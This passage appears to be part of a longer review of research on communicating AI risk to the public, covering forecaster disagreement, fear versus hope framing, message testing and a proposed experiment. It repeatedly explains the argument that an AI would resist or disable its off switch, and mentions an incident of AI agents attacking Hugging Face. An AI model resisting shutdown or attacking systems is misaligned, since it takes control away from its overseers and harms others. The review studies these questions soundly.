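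The best evidence on whether better understanding would settle the dispute comes from a much more intensive project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Over eight weeks in 2023, participants read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and tried to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

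The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in follow-up surveys. But the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In some cases the discussion had little to do with that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

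So people can understand the argument and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The sceptics tended to doubt that multi-step theoretical arguments were useful for forecasting, while the concerned group gave them more weight. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Their position is closer to Thorstad's objection to the last step of the argument than to confusion about why a robot would protect its switch.

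The sceptics said that demonstrations would affect them more than theory. One of the most informative questions the groups found was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, allowing for the chance that evaluators find no such AI.

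These results may not apply to people who have never thought about AI risk. Twenty-two volunteers who will argue for weeks about a forecast are unusual, and summarising an argument is easier than applying it to a new case. Newcomers may disagree for simpler reasons. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, people explained why they rejected a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In about 5% of the answers, people said AI would not be capable of causing harm, usually because it would lack sentience or emotions. The argument about shutdown doesn't claim that AI would have either. In another 8.8%, people said AI would inevitably stay under human control. They may have considered step 4 and rejected it, or they may never have heard the argument.

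### An experiment to measure understanding

Larger experiments on AI messages measure other things. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, for example, describes a dissertation that tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans and measured perceived risk and support for regulation. Hou and colleagues asked reading questions, but only to decide whose answers to keep.

An experiment on understanding would randomly assign people to five groups. Four would get a plain explanation, an analogy, a comic or a real case, and the fifth would read something unrelated, such as an argument about music. The fifth group is necessary because being asked for a p(doom) twice may itself change people's answers.

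The four explanations should contain the same reasoning and take about the same time to read. The plain version could use the two companies from the explanation for Harket's father, and the analogy could use the campaign groups for and against the bypass. The real case is harder to match because the Hugging Face agents didn't resist shutdown, so the writer would have to explain that step separately. Each format should also have several versions by different writers and artists. If the experiment used only one comic and it failed, the cause could be the format or that particular comic.

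Participants would then answer an open question about a goal that none of the explanations had mentioned, such as the greenhouse controller's. They should write their answers in their own words, because a multiple-choice question would give away the instrumental step. The scoring could work like this:

| Answer to "Why might the controller interfere with its off switch?" | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
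| "It can't fix the temperature when it's off." | 2 | Gives the instrumental step |
| "It can't fix the temperature when it's off, but nobody would let it reach the switch." | 2 | Gives the step and disputes a premise |
| "It wants to keep doing its job." | 1 | Mentions the goal but not how shutdown affects it |
| "It doesn't want to die." | 0 | Treats survival as the goal |
| "It wouldn't, because machines have no feelings." | 0 | Rejects a claim about feelings instead |

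A second question would be whether the controller still has a reason to protect its switch after an equally good backup has taken over the greenhouse. Someone who imagines that the controller has a survival instinct might answer the first question well by luck, but would probably say yes to this one.

One person should remove anything from the answers that reveals which group they came from, such as a mention of the bypass or a description of a drawing. Two other people should then score every answer without knowing its group. The researchers should publish the scoring rules before they collect any answers. Otherwise they might have to defend reclassifying an answer after they knew the result, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did.

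About a month later, the same people would answer a similar question about an AI with a different goal, such as sorting a museum's photographs. This would show which explanations people could still use after they had forgotten the details. A funny comic might do worse than plain text on the first day and better a month later, or people might remember the drawings and forget the reasoning.

The groups would need to be much larger than Wilson's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% answering correctly, the researchers would need about 390 people per group. If a quarter of participants didn't return for the second test, they would have to start with about 520 per group, or 2,600 in all. Comparing every format with every other would take more participants. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants who each spent about three minutes on the survey. At that rate, a ten-minute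 session and a five-minute retest would cost roughly $19,000, about a fifth of the estimated average cost of one Rational Animations video. The scorers' time would be extra.

Everyone would also give a p(doom) before reading and after each test. It would be fairer to compare changes in p(doom) between the randomly assigned groups than between people who answered the greenhouse question correctly and those who didn't. People who answer correctly may also be better educated or more interested in AI, and either could affect how they respond to the argument, so a bigger rise among them wouldn't show that understanding had persuaded them. If the plain explanation produced the most correct answers but the real case produced the biggest rise in p(doom), a speaker would have to choose which result they wanted.

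## Do fear, hope or everyday harms reach the public better?

Campaigners often care more about whether people will sign a petition or call a legislator than whether they can explain the argument. Tone might affect whether people act, since a writer can describe the same risk fearfully or hopefully. Theme might too, since a campaign can lead with human extinction or with lost jobs and children's safety. Researchers have tested both, but they mostly recorded what people said they believed or would do rather than their actions.

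### Frightening and hopeful articles

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a dissertation in which Johanna, an Oxford master's student, tested the effect of tone. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse them or because people lose control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

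| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Rose most after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Rose most after the fearful article |
| Intention to read more or start a conversation about the risks | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles |

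On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people in the fearful group and 6 in the control group. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation most on average, but the difference from the other articles could easily be chance. An automatic summary posted under the results still presented it as a finding. Johanna suggests that people who read the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work. That is plausible, but it would mean the article's information about solutions mattered more than its tone. One commenter similarly noted that, with only one article per tone, some other feature of the articles could explain the differences.

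Johanna also advises caution because she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose the statistical analyses. The claim that fear drives support for a pause is also weaker than it looks, because the study randomized only which article people read. People who were already worried about AI may have been both more frightened by an article and more willing to support a pause.

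The length of a message may matter as much as its tone. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave people a single sentence. Support for developing AI was 55% among those whose sentence mentioned the possible end of humanity, 59% among those who read a positive sentence and 58% among those who read neither. An experiment published in the same journal in 2025 used mock news articles of about 400 words. The article on AI's risks, which covered everyday subjects such as jobs, health care and education, lowered people's ratings of AI's effects on their lives by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation, but by only 0.21 points.

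### Which themes do people say would move them?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns should lead with everyday harms. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public awareness of AI's risks; Blue State, a communications agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously and say early warnings about it moved them to act, but they disagree with other campaigners about strategy.

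An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive.

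According to the abstract, existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", and the summary on the Centre for Future Generations website repeats this. In the detailed results, however, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores only compare the messages with each other. Suppose people see a message 1,000 times, and pick it as the most compelling 200 times and the least compelling 350 times. A simple score would be (200 − 350) / 1,000, or −0.15. The message could get that score whether every message on the list would persuade a tenth of readers to sign a petition or none would persuade anyone. The test also didn't ask anyone to sign a real petition.

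Jobs scored best, but the theme could mobilise fewer people than its score suggests. People in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

With only three messages per theme, one badly received message can also pull down the theme's average. The average for mental health fell largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the average was about zero. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored differently. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length, so if the therapist message is typical, all of them were too short to explain why an AI would resist shutdown.

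Many people are concerned about losing control of AI, despite the low ranking. In several polls, about 60% said they were concerned, roughly the same as the shares who worried about jobs (57%) and relationships (60%) in the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries. The message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so people had fewer real incidents to connect with a warning about loss of control.

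### Why might messages about extinction fail?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, while acknowledging that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

People may dismiss warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding more firmly to their existing worldview. On this account, a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention but then triggers defences that lead people to dismiss it.

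The evidence for this defensive reaction is weak. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people in an attempt to repeat a well-known experiment published in 1994. In the original, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. The laboratories found little or no sign of this effect, even when they followed advice from the original researchers. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

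Klein and colleagues note that the effect could still be real in some circumstances. The laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. But Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most ways of analysing the data gave evidence against the effect. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports further failed replications.

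An earlier step in the theory has better support. For Rife, Lambert and colleagues' *Registered Replication Report* (2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries asked people to write about either their own death or dental pain. Afterwards, participants filled in the missing letters in words such as "coff__", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the task straight away. So reminders of death do bring death to mind, but the study did not test whether people then reject what they are told.

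Experiments on AI also don't show the rejection the theory predicts. Johanna's fearful article raised perceived risk more than the hopeful one, and more people at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raised their p(doom) than lowered it. People may still avoid such material when they have a choice, but these studies can't show that because everyone in them had agreed to take part.

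The blob comic's author had this theory in mind when choosing the format, and said in a reply to readers that the manga style and gaming language were partly meant to get round people's defences against thinking about death. Given the failed replications, most readers may not have such defences, but the comic could still attract people who would never open an article.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, a well-established bias that affects even highly educated people. Suppose some measure of AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every four months, reaching 8 after a year. Someone who expects it to keep adding 7 a year would predict 22 after three years, but it would reach 512.

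That could explain why very rapid progress seems unrealistic. It affects how soon people expect powerful AI, but it doesn't stop them from following the argument about shutdown, because the delivery robot has the same reason to disable its off switch whether AI improves quickly or slowly. A campaigner could leave out the growth curve and still give the full argument, though with somewhat less urgency.

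The third explanation is that people have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when we relate it to ourselves. This effect concerns only memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it. Still, the explanation fits the results, since a parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

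They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They reply that viewers could relate to the film because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That reasonably defends their third explanation, but the film is still a problem for the first. If reminders of death made people dismiss a message, a film about millions of deaths should have failed even with viewers who were familiar with bombing.

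### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risks, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." If talk of extinction made people care less about biased software or fake videos, that would be a strong reason to avoid such talk.

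*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

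The table shows how people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group.

| Question and scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause existential harms? (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Could AI cause immediate harms? (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How likely are immediate harms? (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious would immediate harms be? (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

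After correction for the number of tests, both results on existential harms and the first result on immediate harms were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance, is the only result in the table that supports the critics, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Overall, the headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without consistently making them less concerned about present harms.

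People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But the question asked about the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in thirty years would have had to rate it as unlikely.

The experiments also didn't test whether governments or research funders neglect present harms, as critics fear. Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought shortly after reading a few headlines. Individuals can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time.

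Gilardi said in a University of Zurich announcement that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" Hoes's own announcement contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepts the result but strongly objects to that phrase. The objection is fair because the phrase frames existential risk as fiction, which the experiments did not test.

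### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed the best-known short warning about AI, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. They framed the risk by comparison, placing extinction from AI next to pandemics and nuclear war among the large-scale dangers that the world should make it a priority to reduce.

The comparison between AI risk and pandemics or nuclear war is about importance. Most people already consider pandemics and nuclear war serious and expect governments to address them. People also have memories or pictures of both, which should help if Trippenbach and colleagues are right about personal reference points. A comparison with an asteroid impact would have suggested a remote natural event that nobody causes.

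A literal reader may think AI would cause harm in the same way as a virus or a nuclear weapon, but neither of those has a goal that would give it a reason to avoid being stopped. People who reason from these examples may picture a terrorist using AI to make a weapon. That is a real concern, but it is different from the argument that an AI could have a reason to avoid being shut down.

The statement contains no argument, so any persuasive force probably comes from the comparison and the signatures. Leaving out the argument is reasonable in a sentence meant to show that experts are worried, and a longer explanation might have attracted fewer signatures. But someone who agrees with the statement has learned only that experts rank the risk highly. The word "extinction" also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

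Trippenbach and colleagues present Google data showing that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot drew far more interest. The researchers acknowledge that searches are a limited measure of public concern. People can support regulation without looking it up, and a statement aimed at governments may have worked through officials rather than the public.

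### Should a campaign begin with everyday harms?

The case for emphasising everyday harms is more political than psychological. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people favour regulating AI but rank it below other problems, so politicians have little reason to resist industry lobbying. Anger about AI's effects on jobs or children could change that. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They hope that laws passed in response to suicides linked to chatbots would also help prevent a catastrophe.

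Some of the measures they suggest would transfer more easily than others:

| Measure | Use against harm from chatbots | What loss of control would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Check how a chatbot answers a distressed teenager | Check whether an agent interferes with monitoring, including while the company uses it internally |
| Independent audits | Examine complaints and safety records | Examine systems the company has not released |
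| Liability | Compensate families and deter carelessness | Deter the company in advance, since nobody could collect damages after extinction |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Let staff report warnings that managers ignored | Little change |

An inspector with a legal right to enter an AI company could later look for other dangers. But a law that only requires age checks would do almost nothing about an AI agent that resists shutdown. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could stall at symbolic measures, or that companies could portray it as a moral panic. They say campaigners would have to deliberately connect each everyday harm to broader reforms.

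Campaigners who prefer to start with extinction can reply that people drawn in by everyday harms may never make the connection to it. People who joined to protect children could reasonably leave once chatbots had parental controls. They might also feel misled if they later learned that the organisers' main concern was something else. Some evidence supports starting with extinction too. A fearful article about catastrophe increased support for a pause, and headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

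Everyday themes can also give people a picture of AI that makes the argument about shutdown harder to follow. In a pilot survey for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a study of how to talk about bias in AI, 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI. All five described AI as something that finds patterns or connections in large amounts of data. The two most effective definitions made people less likely to describe AI as sentient or conscious, which should also help keep them from mistakenly thinking that an AI fears death.

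However, none of the definitions mentions goals. Someone who has learned that AI is a process for finding patterns may well wonder why a process would resist being switched off. The survey's measure of understanding also favored the definitions, because one of its nine questions was whether AI is designed to search for patterns in data.

Concern about jobs is a better way to introduce the argument. People who expect AI to replace a manager are already imagining a system that takes a broad objective, makes plans and carries them out without help, which is most of what the argument's first step assumes. A leaflet about jobs could adapt the explanation for Harket's father, with one AI replacing a purchasing manager and another a sales manager.

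Researchers could add that explanation to half the copies of a leaflet asking people to sign a real petition. They would count the signatures for each version and ask both groups of readers the question about the greenhouse controller. If the longer leaflet taught readers the argument without reducing the number of signatures, a campaign could begin with jobs and still explain why an AI might resist being switched off. If many fewer people signed, the campaign would have to decide how many signatures it would give up for better-informed supporters.
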